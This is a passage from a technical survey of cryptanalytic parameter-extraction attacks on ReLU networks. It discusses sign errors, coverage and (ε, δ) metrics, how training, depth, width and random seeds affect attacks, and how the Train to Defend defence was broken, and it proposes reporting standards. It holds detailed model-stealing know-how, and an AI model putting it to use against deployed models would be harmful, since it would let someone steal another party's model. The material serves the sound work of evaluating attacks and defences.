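A copy can also fail when every signature is correct but some neurons have the wrong sign. Foerster and colleagues measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons by reversing the signs of neurons that were hard to resolve with their sign test. They report that one wrong sign in layer 2 lowered "test accuracy" to 0.9451 "compared to the original model". Five wrong signs lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.68, and 28 lowered it to 0.268.

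The 94.51% most likely means that the altered network gave the same label as the original on that share of the test images. The caption to a plot of a similar test describes the measure as accuracy relative to the original model's predictions, which is fidelity. The percentage could also mean that the altered network's accuracy was 94.51% of the original's. These numbers cannot be ordinary test accuracy, because a fully connected network of this size classifies far fewer than 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

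The wrong signs are in layer 3 according to the caption but in layer 2 according to the text, so there may have been two tests. According to the caption, the results range from 0.55 to 0.68 because of the order in which the researchers reversed five neurons, but the order makes no difference once all five are reversed. The range must have another source, perhaps different choices of the five neurons.

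The effect is large under either reading. Getting one neuron out of 1,024 wrong lowered the measure by about 5%, and getting 28 wrong brought it most of the way down to the 0.1 expected from random guessing among ten classes. A real attack would probably do worse, because the later layers in this test apparently kept their true weights. An attacker with one wrong sign in layer 2 would usually fail to recover the signatures in layer 3. For an attack on a deep network, getting 127 of 128 signs right is therefore closer to a failure than to a score of 99%.

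### Coverage, (ε, δ) and the input region

Unlike (ε, δ)-equivalence, coverage separates a faulty copy's errors due to missing weights from those due to imprecise ones, which is why Liu and colleagues introduced it. It requires no tolerance, and the scale of the outputs does not affect it. However, it is parameter-free, as they call it, only when every unrecovered weight is absent. If an attack returns a wrong value, or a whole neuron with the wrong sign, the evaluator has to decide how wrong a weight may be before it counts as unrecovered. Coverage is also all-or-nothing, because an input counts as uncovered even if the missing weight changes the output by a millionth.

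An (ε, δ) test compares outputs, so it detects wrong signs, wrong biases and missing weights according to how much they change the output. But it doesn't identify the cause of an error, and the meaning of ε depends on the task. The choice of δ matters even more. Carlini and colleagues use the term functional equivalence with δ = 10^-9, which allows one input in a billion to exceed the tolerance, while the end-to-end result for the 784-8x8-1 network is a (2.96 × 10^-5, 0.25) extraction, which allows one in four.

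Liu and colleagues chose δ = 0.25 because it is about the share of the region that their copy does not cover. When they plotted ε against δ, ε fell steeply until δ reached roughly that share and then levelled off. The steep part reflects missing weights, and the flat part reflects numerical precision. Publishing this curve with the coverage is better than publishing a single (ε, δ) pair, because readers can look up ε at the δ that another paper used.

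These numbers cannot be interpreted without knowing the input region. Carlini and colleagues describe theirs in two ways. Beside the main results, it is the set of inputs with every value between 0 and 1, but in the results section it is a ball whose radius equals the input dimension. In 784 dimensions, the first region extends at most 28 from the origin, while the ball extends to 784. Liu and colleagues use a box with every value between −1,000 and 1,000, where a typical point is about 16,000 from the origin. The Gaussian inputs of Ito and colleagues are typically about 28 from the origin.

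Liu and colleagues chose such a large box to keep most neurons from being always active or always inactive, which would have made the target effectively smaller and easier to extract. But that far from the origin, the biases contribute little to the output, so relative error there is a weak test of whether the biases are right. Valid MNIST images also occupy a vanishingly small part of the box, so a copy with 74.82% coverage could be right on anywhere from none to all of them.

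Small changes to the region can also change the reported coverage, even when the attack and the target stay the same. On their CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.90% of the effective weights and reached 73.47% coverage. Most of the lost coverage came from one weight attached to a neuron that is active on 98% of the box. They expect that shrinking the box slightly would raise coverage substantially. A neuron that is active everywhere in the box acts as a fixed linear function, so the attacker can absorb it into the final layer without identifying it.

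A benchmark should therefore choose at least two input regions in advance. One should be wide, to test whether the attack recovered the whole network. Another should be the dataset's test images, to show whether the copy works on the inputs the target was built for.

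## The target's training data and training method

Two networks with the same architecture string can be very different targets, because training determines the weights and therefore how often each neuron is active. Three effects of training matter most to attacks that recover parameters: many weights end up close to zero, some neurons are rarely active, and some neurons have nearly the same weights as their neighbours.

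### How training changes what an attack measures

The ratios in a signature become unreliable when the divisor is tiny, because the same measurement error changes the ratio more. If a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and the attack measures each of them 0.00001 too high, the ratio comes out as 4.9996 instead of 5. If the first weight is 0.0001, the same error turns a ratio of 5,000 into about 4,545. Foerster and colleagues found that weights cluster around zero much more in networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 than in networks trained on random data. The refinement step of the 2020 attack, which sharpens the recovered weights, did not work on their MNIST networks until they changed it, partly by rejecting any solution with a value below 10^-5.

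Rarely active neurons slow down the search for critical points because few random lines cross their boundaries. In the original implementation, the general search continues until it has at least three critical points for every neuron in the layer. One rarely active neuron can therefore prolong the search while the attack collects more points for all the others, and each round the attack has to sort all the points by neuron again. Foerster and colleagues sped this up by discarding redundant points.

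Crowded neurons mainly affect sign recovery. Suppose a network outputs A − B, where A and B are neurons in the same layer. A has weights (1, 0) and is at one of its critical points, and B is active. The sign test of Canales-Martínez and colleagues takes a step of, say, 0.01 each way along A's weights and picks the side where the output changes more as A's active side. If B has weights (0, 1), the step does not affect B. The output changes by 0.01 on A's active side and not at all on the other, so the test picks the correct side. If B has weights (0.8, 0.6), the step also changes B by 0.008. The output changes by 0.002 on A's active side and by 0.008 on its inactive side, so the test picks the wrong side.

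Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that testing more critical points would fix such errors, but Foerster and colleagues found that for many networks, testing more than about 25 points gave no more correct signs. They also altered two hard neurons in an MNIST-trained 784-32x8-1 network. The test returned the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved the neurons' weights closer to those of their neighbours, and the right sign with high confidence when they moved them further away. Although limited to two neurons, this is direct evidence that crowded weights cause the errors.

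### Random data against MNIST

The same researchers timed signature recovery on the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. They trained some of the networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on randomly generated data, a kind of target taken from the 2020 attack, and others on MNIST. The times are means over four extraction seeds, in idealised runs that assume a correct first layer.

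| Width of hidden layers | Random data, training seed 1 | MNIST, training seed 2 | MNIST, training seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.4 s | 12.8 s | – |
| 16 | 7.2 s | 19.2 s | – |
| 32 | 22.6 s | 98.1 s | – |
| 64 | 135 s | 496 s | 4,650 s |

The two 784-64x2-1 networks trained with seed 1 are the only pair that matches in width, depth and training seed. The mean time rises from 135 to 4,650 seconds, a factor of 34. The standard deviations across extraction seeds were about 54 and 1,265 seconds, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the increase.

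In the other rows, the random-data and MNIST networks have different training seeds, so the ratios mix the effects of data and seed. The seed matters a good deal, since the MNIST network with seed 2 took less than four times as long as the random-data network of the same width. The matched pair shows that training data can change the time by a factor of 34, but one pair is not enough to estimate the usual factor.

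The matched pair's query counts differ much less, at about 0.9 million and 4.9 million. The time per query therefore rose about sixfold, which suggests that much of the extra time went into processing the answers. The effect of the training data would appear as a factor of 5 in a paper that counted only queries and 34 in one that counted only hours.

All these times exclude refinement. In a separate test on small random-data networks, refinement took 26% to 82% of the signature time, or at most about five times as long as the rest of signature recovery. On MNIST networks, it took up to 33 times as long as the rest, so including it would probably widen the gap.

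Sign recovery took about seven seconds on both networks in the matched pair, but Foerster and colleagues report that it was significantly more accurate for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than for those trained on random data. They did not test why, but redundancy among neurons may be part of the reason. Of 14 networks with eight hidden layers trained on the two image sets, 13 had at most four signs recovered incorrectly. The other, an MNIST network 256 neurons wide, had ten. Its extra width had hardly improved its accuracy, so many of its neurons were probably near-duplicates.

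Results on random-data targets therefore cannot be converted into results on MNIST targets by a single factor. The paper's headline speed-up for sign recovery, "up to 14.8 times", comes from random-data networks with at most 100 inputs, so it may not hold for MNIST targets.

"Random" can also mean an untrained network, which Ito and colleagues used as their baseline. They found that training made signs harder to recover. Their test compares the target neuron's weights with the orientation of the decision boundary on either side of a bend. That orientation is a weighted sum of the active neurons' weights, so it should contain the target neuron's weights only on the active side. But if training has pointed several neurons in similar directions, the orientation on the inactive side also resembles the target neuron's weights. The final version of their test reduces the influence of directions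 that many neurons in the layer share. The two results are compatible because they come from different baselines and different sign tests.

### Neurons that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues (2024) noted that their hard-label attack can fail in extreme situations, such as when a neuron does not affect the decision boundary, but considered these unlikely in normally trained networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a related problem that does arise under normal training.

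A neuron is called dead if it is active with probability at most ε on inputs from a stated distribution, and persistent if it is *inactive* with probability at most ε. If ε is below 1/N, an attacker with a budget of N queries is unlikely to see such a neuron switch between active and inactive.

To find out how common these neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using five seeds for each. Average test accuracies were 94.7% and 84.8%, respectively. On Gaussian inputs, the lowest probability of any neuron in a layer being active fell exponentially with depth, as did the lowest probability of being inactive. Training may not be the only cause, because the plots also include an untrained network, and the description of the decline does not distinguish that network from the trained ones.

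These probabilities determine how often an attack finds a neuron. If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its boundary with probability 2p(1 − p). Among a million bends in the decision boundary, each neuron's share of the bends was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that is active half the time should therefore be found about 250 times as often as one active on one input in a thousand.

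Missing a persistent neuron does more harm than missing a dead one, which only passes on zero, because the next layer uses the persistent neuron's changing output. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes q + r + p − 15, where q and r come from neurons the attacker has recovered and p comes from a persistent neuron the attacker has missed. At the critical points, q + r equals 15 − p. If p varies between 8 and 12, q + r varies between 3 and 7, and no fixed boundary in terms of q and r fits all the points. The best fit also gives the wrong ratio between the weights of q and r if p is correlated with one of them.

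Ito and colleagues proved a bound on this error. In their analysis, the error disappears only in special cases, such as when the persistent neuron's variation is uncorrelated, on average, with the variation of the rest of the sum. They see no reason to expect such a case in a trained network. They then left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovered neurons in the tenth. The error shrank as they used more bends but then levelled off, so more queries would not have removed it. They address the error with the next-layer method they also use for unreachable weights.

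Ito and colleagues found no persistent neurons in their 2026 end-to-end attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers. Both papers trained with the Adam optimiser for 30 epochs, but the learning rate was 10^-5 for the 20-layer networks and 10^-3 for the 2026 networks. Depth is the more likely explanation for the difference, but these experiments cannot rule out the learning rate. Whoever trains a benchmark target can check it for persistent neurons by running a large sample of inputs through it and publishing how often each neuron is active.

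### A target built with orthogonal weights

Carlini and colleagues ran their end-to-end hard-label demonstration on an artificial target that avoids most of these difficulties. It has 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. The weight vectors of any two neurons in a layer are orthogonal (at right angles), and the neurons are active about half the time.

Ito and colleagues explain how this helps with the signs. The attack starts at a bend caused by the target neuron and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The target neuron passes the movement on only on its active side, so a later neuron should switch sooner there. In a trained network, other neurons in the same layer also respond to the movement and can make a later neuron switch on the inactive side, as neuron B did in the example with weights (0.8, 0.6). The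 attack therefore has to take a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

On the artificial network, the attack first looks for a bend where every neuron in the earlier layers is active. Because the weights are orthogonal, a walk from there on the inactive side changes nothing in the later layers until an earlier neuron switches, so if a later neuron switches first, the walk must be on the active side. This makes the vote almost certain to be correct if the measurements are precise enough.

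The method does not transfer easily to networks with ordinary weights, trained or untrained, because such starting points are hard to find in them. The artificial network's orthogonal weights, tuned biases and small number of layers all make these points easier to find. Even if an attacker found one in a trained network, the network's weights would generally not be orthogonal.

The demonstration shows that every step, from collecting bends to recovering signs, can run on labels alone. This was worth showing because earlier experiments had read some values from inside the network. But the demonstration's query count and success rate apply to this kind of target, so they belong in a separate category from results on trained networks.

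### Training a network to resist extraction

A model's owner can also use training to make extraction harder. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons, wᵢ and wⱼ are their weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons had identical weights and biases, they would switch at the same inputs, and the change in slope at a critical point would mix their contributions. Real pairs are only similar, but Kurian and Aysu argued that they would still switch together often enough to stop the attack. The defence changed accuracy by less than 1% and adds no overhead when the model is in use. Existing attacks extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours, but could not extract the protected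 ones within 48 hours.

A year later, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* traced the failure to a different cause. The attack could still measure neurons one at a time, but it then grouped the measurements wrongly. The researchers made about 1.6 million small test steps around critical points in the six protected MNIST networks that the defenders had published. With steps of up to about 0.00003, none switched two first-layer neurons at once. For a network with 784 inputs, the attack's original grouping rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about ten of their weight ratios agreed, however much the rest differed. This produced false matches involving every first-layer neuron in the protected networks with two hidden layers, but no false matches in the ordinary networks used for comparison.

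The new rule compares all the weights that two measurements share, using a single scale, and also checks the biases. With this one change, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, and the largest relative error was about 2 × 10^-7. The experiments stop at first-layer signatures, so they do not demonstrate a full extraction. But they show that a timeout is weak evidence that a target is hard to extract, because a flaw in one step of the attack can also cause a timeout.

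The training method can therefore change the ranking of attacks as well as their speed. On ordinary networks, the old grouping rule made no errors, so the new one had little room to improve on it. On protected networks, one rule recovered everything and the other recovered nothing. A benchmark could include both kinds of target but should report their results separately.

### What to report about training

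The cases above suggest what to include under the training data and method that Foerster and colleagues ask for:

- the dataset, any resizing of the inputs and any rescaling of their values
- the initialisation of weights and biases
- the loss, including any penalty terms
- the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs
- any pre-trained weights, and which layers training left unchanged
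- the final accuracy on test data
- the trained weights themselves, as a file

The size of the extraction problem depends on how the data is preprocessed as well as which dataset is used. *Normal Alignment*, for example, shrinks MNIST images from 784 pixels to 64 and CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 values to 192. Its MNIST networks therefore have about a twelfth as many weights per first-layer neuron as networks trained on full-size digits. Rescaling pixel values can also affect which weights change during training. The corner pixels of MNIST are zero in every image, and the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights attached to those pixels keep their random initial values unless a penalty shrinks them. Subtracting the average brightness from every pixel makes the corners nonzero, so training changes those weights as well.

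The loss and accuracy help readers judge what the network learned. A network with one output cannot use the ten-class loss standard for digit recognition, so 784-16x8-1 and 784-16x8-10 networks "trained on MNIST" have learned different tasks. Foerster and colleagues' MNIST networks with two hidden layers had accuracies from 67% to 94%, and few companies would deploy a digit classifier at the lower end of that range. Pre-training matters because an attacker can download any layer that the target copied unchanged from a public model.

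Ito and colleagues (2026) give a good short example of a training description. They drew the initial weights by Kaiming normal initialisation, a standard method that scales random weights to the number of inputs, and trained for 30 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 10^-3 and cross-entropy loss over ten classes. Adding the batch size, the pixel scaling and the test accuracy would take one more sentence. They did not need to describe training for the attack on the protected networks, because Kurian and Aysu had released the trained models, so the old and new grouping rules could be run on the same targets.

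## Layer width, network depth and the layer attacked

Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 100,480 weights and a single hidden layer in under an hour. But Foerster and colleagues stopped after 36 hours of attacking a layer with only 272 parameters, the fourth of eight hidden layers. A total parameter count does not show where in the network the parameters are.

### Where the parameters are

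With image inputs, the first layer often holds most of the parameters. The counts in this table include biases.

| Architecture | First layer | Later hidden layers | Output layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-16x2-1 | 12,560 | 272 | 17 | 12,849 |
| 784-16x8-1 | 12,560 | 1,904 | 17 | 14,481 |
| 784-64x2-1 | 50,240 | 4,160 | 65 | 54,465 |
| 3072-256x8-10 | 786,688 | 460,544 | 2,570 | 1,249,802 |
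| 784-256x16-1 | 200,960 | 986,880 | 257 | 1,188,097 |

Increasing the number of 16-neuron hidden layers from two to eight adds only 13% to the total number of parameters. An attack that recovered only the first three hidden layers of the deeper network would have 90% of its parameters.

The first layer takes many queries but is straightforward, because the attacker can change one pixel and leave the others alone. The output layer is easier in the raw-output setting, because it has no ReLU and an attacker who has recovered every hidden layer can compute its inputs. In 784-16x8-1, each answer from the oracle then gives one linear equation in 16 weights and a bias, so 17 independent equations are enough. Foerster and colleagues solved this layer in 0.01 seconds with 100 queries. Liu and colleagues reuse answers from earlier steps and need no new queries.

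Middle layers are harder to extract because the attacker can control their inputs only through the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can produce any desired small change inside a network only if its layers never get wider from input to output, and even then not always.

In convolutional networks, early layers can have fewer weights than later ones. In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a modern version of LeNet-5, a classic network for reading digits. Its two convolutional layers have 2,550 weights in total, and its first fully connected layer has 48,000. Recovering the convolutional layers took about 164 million queries, and recovering them along with most of that fully connected layer took about 166 million, so about 5% of the recovered weights accounted for almost all the queries.

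### The same layer in shallow and deep networks

Every hidden layer after the first in a 16-wide network has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and 272 parameters. Foerster and colleagues timed signature recovery on several of these layers in MNIST networks, assuming that the earlier layers were correct.

| Network | Training seed | Layer attacked | Hidden layers before / after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
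| 784-16x2-1 | 2 | 2 | 1 / 0 | 19 s |
| 784-16x8-1 | 2 | 2 | 1 / 6 | 470 s |
| 784-16x3-1 | 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 | 1,854 s |
| 784-16x3-1 | 1 | 3 | 2 / 0 | about 69,000 s |
| 784-16x8-1 | 2 | 4 | 3 / 4 | 6 of 16 neurons after 36 h |
| 784-16x8-1 | 2 | 8 | 7 / 0 | 0 of 16 neurons after 36 h |

"Depth" here can mean the number of hidden layers before the target layer or the number after it. Adding six layers after the second layer made the second layer about 25 times slower to recover. But the second layer of the three-layer network took even longer, although only one hidden layer followed it. That network had a different training seed, and its recovery times had a standard deviation of about 1,400 seconds across extraction seeds, so the factor of 25 is not a general effect of depth.

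The number of queries rose much less than the time, from about 192,000 to 527,000. One plausible reason is that the second layer has half of the hidden neurons in the shallow network but only an eighth in the deep one. If random lines crossed every neuron's boundary equally often, the attack would need four times as many critical points to get the same number from the second layer. It would also have to compare every pair of those points, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points.

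Layers before the target seem to hinder the attack more than layers after it. In the three-layer network, the third layer took 37 times as long as the second, although it is the last hidden layer. The eighth layer of the deepest network is also the last hidden layer, and the attack recovered none of its neurons. These limits are partly due to the attack, since Liu and colleagues later recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer of the same architecture.

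### Equations with too few independent directions

Liu and colleagues found two causes for these failures. One of them, rank deficiency, comes from the layers before the target. At a critical point, the attacker nudges the input in many directions, measures the change in slope, and solves linear equations for the neuron's weights. The equations have one unknown for each of the s active neurons in the previous layer. The attacker can move those neurons' outputs in r independent directions, and if r is smaller than s, the equations have many solutions. Every nudge passes through all the earlier layers, so r cannot exceed the number of active neurons in any of them.

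For example, suppose two first-layer neurons are active, with outputs u and v, and three second-layer neurons are active, with outputs u, v and u + v. A third-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 1) computes 2u + 3v plus its bias. The weights (2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2) also give 2u + 3v, so more queries around this point cannot distinguish the three sets of weights. The original attack could then continue with a wrong signature.

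A second critical point of the same neuron may settle the matter. Suppose that v's neuron is inactive there and another first-layer neuron, with output w, is active, so that the second layer passes on u, w and u + 2w. The third-layer neuron now computes 2u + 4w. Calling its weights a, b and c, and using the same scale at both points, we have:

- first point: a + c = 2 and b + c = 3
- second point: a + c = 2 and b + 2c = 4

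Only (1, 2, 1) satisfies all of these. Liu and colleagues intersect the two solution sets this way, but they also need evidence that both points belong to the same neuron. With three weights and an unknown scale, two such sets usually intersect even if the points come from different neurons. They therefore require more equations than unknowns, so that an accidental match is very unlikely. This example has three of each, so their attack would reject the merge and look for points with more active neurons in common.

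In the fourth layer of a 784-8x8-1 network, only about 6% of critical points gave the original attack a unique solution. We would expect about 44% if every neuron were active independently half the time, so the activity of each trained layer matters as well as the depth. Intersections made at least 90% of the points usable.

Making all the layers wider would not remove the problem. Under the same assumption, the expected share for the fourth layer falls towards a third as width grows, because the third layer must have the fewest active neurons of the first three. Networks that narrow towards the output are easier, since their earlier layers are wider and tend to have more active neurons. The three-hidden-layer target that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 was 40-20-10-10-1.

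Results with Leaky ReLU fit this explanation. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so an inactive neuron still passes on some information. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared it with ReLU in extraction runs with privileged access to the target's internals. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic architecture, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, across eight search seeds. The advantage did not hold in every architecture and layer, so inactive neurons are probably only part of the difficulty.

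Rank also affects sign recovery. In the sign test of Ito and colleagues, the alignment between a neuron's weights and the decision boundary should vary more on the active side. In their approximate model, its variances are:

- inactive side: 1/r
- active side: 1/r + κ/a, where κ = m / (m − r − 1)

Here r is the rank at the target layer's input, a is the number of active neurons in the target layer, and m is the number of other neurons in that layer. In a 128-wide layer with 64 active neurons, the variance on the active side is 2.8 times the variance on the other side when the rank is 60. At a rank of 20, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the attacker needs more bends to tell the two sides apart.

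### Deeper neurons mistaken for the target layer

The second cause is the layers after the target. A random search finds critical points of neurons in every layer, and the attacker does not know which layer each point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues expected points from deeper neurons to give inconsistent weights, which the attack could discard. They considered it exceedingly unlikely that two such points would agree by chance.

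Liu and colleagues showed that the agreement need not be due to chance. In the 2-3-2-1 network from the introduction, when the first and third neurons of the first layer are active and the second is inactive, the second neuron of the next layer computes −0.5x + 7y − 31. Its boundary in that region is a straight line that includes critical points at x = 0, x = 2 and x = 4. All three give the same weight ratio, 1 to −14, so an attacker recovering the first layer could wrongly conclude that it has a neuron with signature (1, −14).

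Critical points of one deeper neuron can form a false group when they share the same pattern of active and inactive neurons from the target layer up to that neuron. The original attack accepted any group of more than two matching points and stopped when it had as many groups as the layer had neurons. False groups could therefore take the place of real neurons and end the search too early.

An attacker can detect a false group by following its boundary further. A first-layer boundary is straight everywhere, but the line in the example bends at about x = 6.9, where the inactive first-layer neuron becomes active, so at x = 10 the attacker would find no change of slope on the original line. Liu and colleagues use a version of this test that works in any layer, with about 100 check points for each critical point. A bend at a neuron that the attack has not yet recovered shows that the point is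 deeper, but the absence of a bend is inconclusive.

They therefore also discard groups that are small, have many missing weights, or match many points already identified as deeper. These filters can remove a real neuron, because if a target-layer neuron is the only active one in its layer at a deeper critical point, that point gives the neuron's own weights. Liu and colleagues encountered two such neurons in their experiments.

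In the hard-label setting, Ito and colleagues report similar false groups and partly recovered signatures. They also found another source of error that does not arise when the attacker sees raw outputs. Several bends can share one stretch of the decision boundary, and the attack can misclassify the orientation of that stretch as a neuron's signature.

### What extra width changes

Extra width makes false groups rarer. More neurons divide the input space into smaller regions, so two critical points of a deeper neuron are less likely to share an activation pattern. Liu and colleagues tested this on the fourth layer of a 784-256x16-1 network with 100,000 critical points. They obtained 189 groups of more than two points, only three of which belonged to other layers. These three false groups contained 3, 3 and 4 points, while 177 groups had at least five. Requiring five points would therefore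 remove every false group, but also nine correct ones.

The 186 correct groups cover at most 186 of the layer's 256 neurons, so at least 70 are missing and the layer was not extracted. Only about 12% of the critical points belonged to the fourth layer. The work of finding points grows in proportion to their number, but intersecting them takes work that grows at least with the square of that number, and 100,000 points make about five billion pairs.

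Liu and colleagues propose discarding points whose recovered weights vary unusually widely, because weights from deeper neurons should vary more. In their test, this raised the fourth layer's share of the points to as much as 26.5%, which they estimate would make the intersections at least five times faster. They could not measure the speed-up because they reached the limits of their hardware.

The filter may depend on how the weights are scaled. In their simplified model, half the neurons in each layer of width d are active, and the weights have variance σ². If the mean weight is zero, the variance of the recovered weights is multiplied by dσ²/2 for each layer beyond the target. Kaiming initialisation sets σ² to 2/d, which makes this factor 1, so the model predicts no difference between layers. The filter worked on their trained network, but a result from one network does not show that it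 would work on a target with differently scaled weights.

Signs seem to be easier to recover in wide networks. Liu and colleagues ran the older sign test of Canales-Martínez and colleagues on layers two to eight, and it got 12 of 56 signs wrong on the 784-8x8-1 network and 15 of 1,792 wrong on a 3072-256x8-10 network. However, the second network also had ten outputs and a different dataset, and both can affect the test.

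Foerster and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of how width affects the running time of the older signature attack. They used random-data networks with 784 inputs, two hidden layers and one training seed. From width 32 to width 128, the second layer's parameters increased 16-fold, its queries 18-fold and its signature time 34-fold. Their other series, from 10-5x2-1 to 100-50x2-1, changes the number of inputs along with the width, so it cannot separate the two effects.

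### How papers count parameters

The abstract by Foerster and colleagues reports extracting "a 16,721 parameter model with 2 hidden layers" in 98 minutes. Their appendix identifies this model as 784-64x2-1. With biases, its parameter count is:

- first layer: 784 × 64 + 64 = 50,240
- second layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- output layer: 64 + 1 = 65
- total: 54,465

The version that Foerster and colleagues published in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings still gives 16,721 parameters. That number is probably the sum of 12,560 parameters for the first layer of a 16-wide network and 4,096 for the second layer of a 64-wide one, both listed in their results table, plus 65 for the output layer. They do not show this sum, so this is an inference. But no network with 784 inputs, two equally wide hidden layers and one output has 16,721 parameters, with or without biases. Counting biases, a width of 20 gives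 16,141 and a width of 21 gives 16,969. The target was more than three times as large as the abstract suggests.

The count of 4,096 also omits 64 biases, although the same table includes biases for layers of 8, 16, 32 and 128 neurons. In another table, Foerster and colleagues list 2,550 parameters beside 100-50x2-1, but this counts only the second layer, and the whole network has 7,651.

Carlini and colleagues, who leave out biases, report 420 parameters for a 10-20-20-1 network. The network has 620 weights, and the difference of 200 equals the number of weights in the first layer. Convolutional networks add another choice about what to count, because a layer uses the same weights at many positions. The first layer of LeNet-5 has 150 distinct weights, but the equivalent fully connected matrix has about 4.8 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

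Readers can check such totals against a full architecture string if the string is correct. Liu and colleagues say in the text that their CIFAR-10 network has one output, but their results tables list ten. The nine extra outputs add only 81 parameters, but they also help the attacker.

### Reporting each layer and designing a sweep

For each layer attacked, a paper should report:

- its width and the width of the layer before it, with the number of neurons in each that actually switch within the input region
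- the number of hidden layers before and after it
- whether the earlier layers came from the attack or from the true model
- the number of critical points collected, the share that belonged to this layer, and the share that gave a unique solution
- the complete neurons, effective weights and signs recovered
- the queries and time for signatures and for signs, with any time limit

A network's nominal width can overstate how hard it is to extract. In the input region that Liu and colleagues used, their 784-8x8-1 network behaves like 784-8-7-8-7-6-7-8-6-1 because some neurons are always active or always inactive. Whether an attack is given the earlier layers or has to recover them matters more as depth increases. On the 784-16x8-1 network, their idealised runs reached all eight hidden layers, but their end-to-end attack stopped at the seventh, where it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, at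 low precision.

Chen and colleagues present some of this compactly in their results table, which highlights the attacked layers within each architecture and marks the result that relied on correct earlier layers. Readers can see that the LeNet-5 result covers only the convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in one fully connected layer.

A sweep over depth should change the layers before or after the target, but not both. A sweep over width should likewise change one layer at a time. The following designs use 32-wide networks as a base:

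| What changes | Networks | Layer attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Layers after the target | 784-32x3-1, 784-32x5-1, 784-32x7-1 | 3 in each |
| Layers before the target | 784-32x3-1, 784-32x4-1, 784-32x5-1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Width of the layer before | 784-32-w-32-32-1, with w = 16, 32, 64 | 3 in each |
| Width of the target layer | 784-32-32-w-32-1, with w = 16, 32, 64 | 3 in each |

In the second design, exactly one hidden layer always follows the target layer. The third design should show rank deficiency most clearly. At w = 64, about 32 neurons in the second layer might be active but only about 16 in the first, so almost no critical point would give a unique solution by itself.

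Retraining each network also changes the weights of the target layer, so every architecture needs several training seeds. When only the number of layers after the target varies, the experimenter can avoid this problem by training the shortest network first, copying its first three layers into the longer ones, and training only the layers that follow. The target layer then has the same weights in every network. But networks built this way may differ from those a company would train all at once, so it would be sensible to include a few trained the ordinary way as a check.

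## Random seeds and failed runs

Foerster and colleagues trained two 784-64x2-1 networks on MNIST that differed only in their training seed. Recovering the second layer's signatures took 496 seconds on average for one network and 4,650 seconds for the other.

This gap affects the headline time of 98 minutes for a network of this shape, compared with about 150 for the older code. The second layer's time and query count match those of the faster network. The first layer took 90 of the 98 minutes. If it took equally long on the slower network, the total would be about 168 minutes. Someone who ran the new attack on that network and compared the result with the published 150 minutes would then conclude that the new attack was slower.

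### What each seed changes

The training seed changes the target, while the extraction seed changes only the attack's search, and both can matter a great deal. Foerster and colleagues report that changing only the extraction seed changed the running time by 938 seconds on a 64-wide MNIST network. On the second layer of 784-16x8-1, running times differed by up to eight hours, but they changed both seeds, so we cannot tell which caused the difference.

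Repeating the attack with more extraction seeds improves the estimate for one target but provides no information about other targets. A hundred extractions of one network are all measurements of a single target, so counting them as a hundred independent targets is a mistake. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent observations.

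Each of the two 64-wide networks had four extraction runs, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap between their mean times is about 2,200 to 6,100 seconds, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the gap. But two networks are too few to estimate how often changing the training seed makes a ninefold difference. For two 128-wide networks trained on random data, the means were 759 and 1,041 seconds, a gap that luck in the search could easily produce.

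### What four runs can show

The clearest example of variation between extraction seeds is the second layer of a 784-16x3-1 network. With seeds 0, 10 and 42, the attack took over 1,000 seconds each time and returned 4, 5 and 10 wrong neurons out of 16. With seed 40, it took 54 seconds and made no errors. Foerster and colleagues summarise the times by a mean of 1,854 seconds and a variance of 2 million. From these we get:

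- standard deviation: √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414 seconds
- standard error of the mean: 1,414 / √4 ≈ 707 seconds
- 95% t-interval: 1,854 ± 3.182 × 707, or about −400 to 4,100 seconds

The multiplier 3.182 comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for the poor estimate of the standard deviation that four runs give. The method also assumes that the times are roughly normally distributed, which is clearly wrong here because no attack can finish in negative time.

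Other summaries avoid the negative number, but they answer different questions. The paper does not list the three slow times, but runs of 54, 1,700, 2,200 and 3,464 seconds would give almost exactly the published mean and variance. For those four invented times, the summaries would be:

| Summary | Centre | Range or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, t-interval | 1,854 s | −400 to 4,100 s |
| Median, full range | 1,950 s | 54 to 3,464 s |
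| Geometric mean, t-interval on a log scale | 915 s | 44 to 19,000 s |
| Mean, bootstrap interval | 1,854 s | 590 to 3,020 s |

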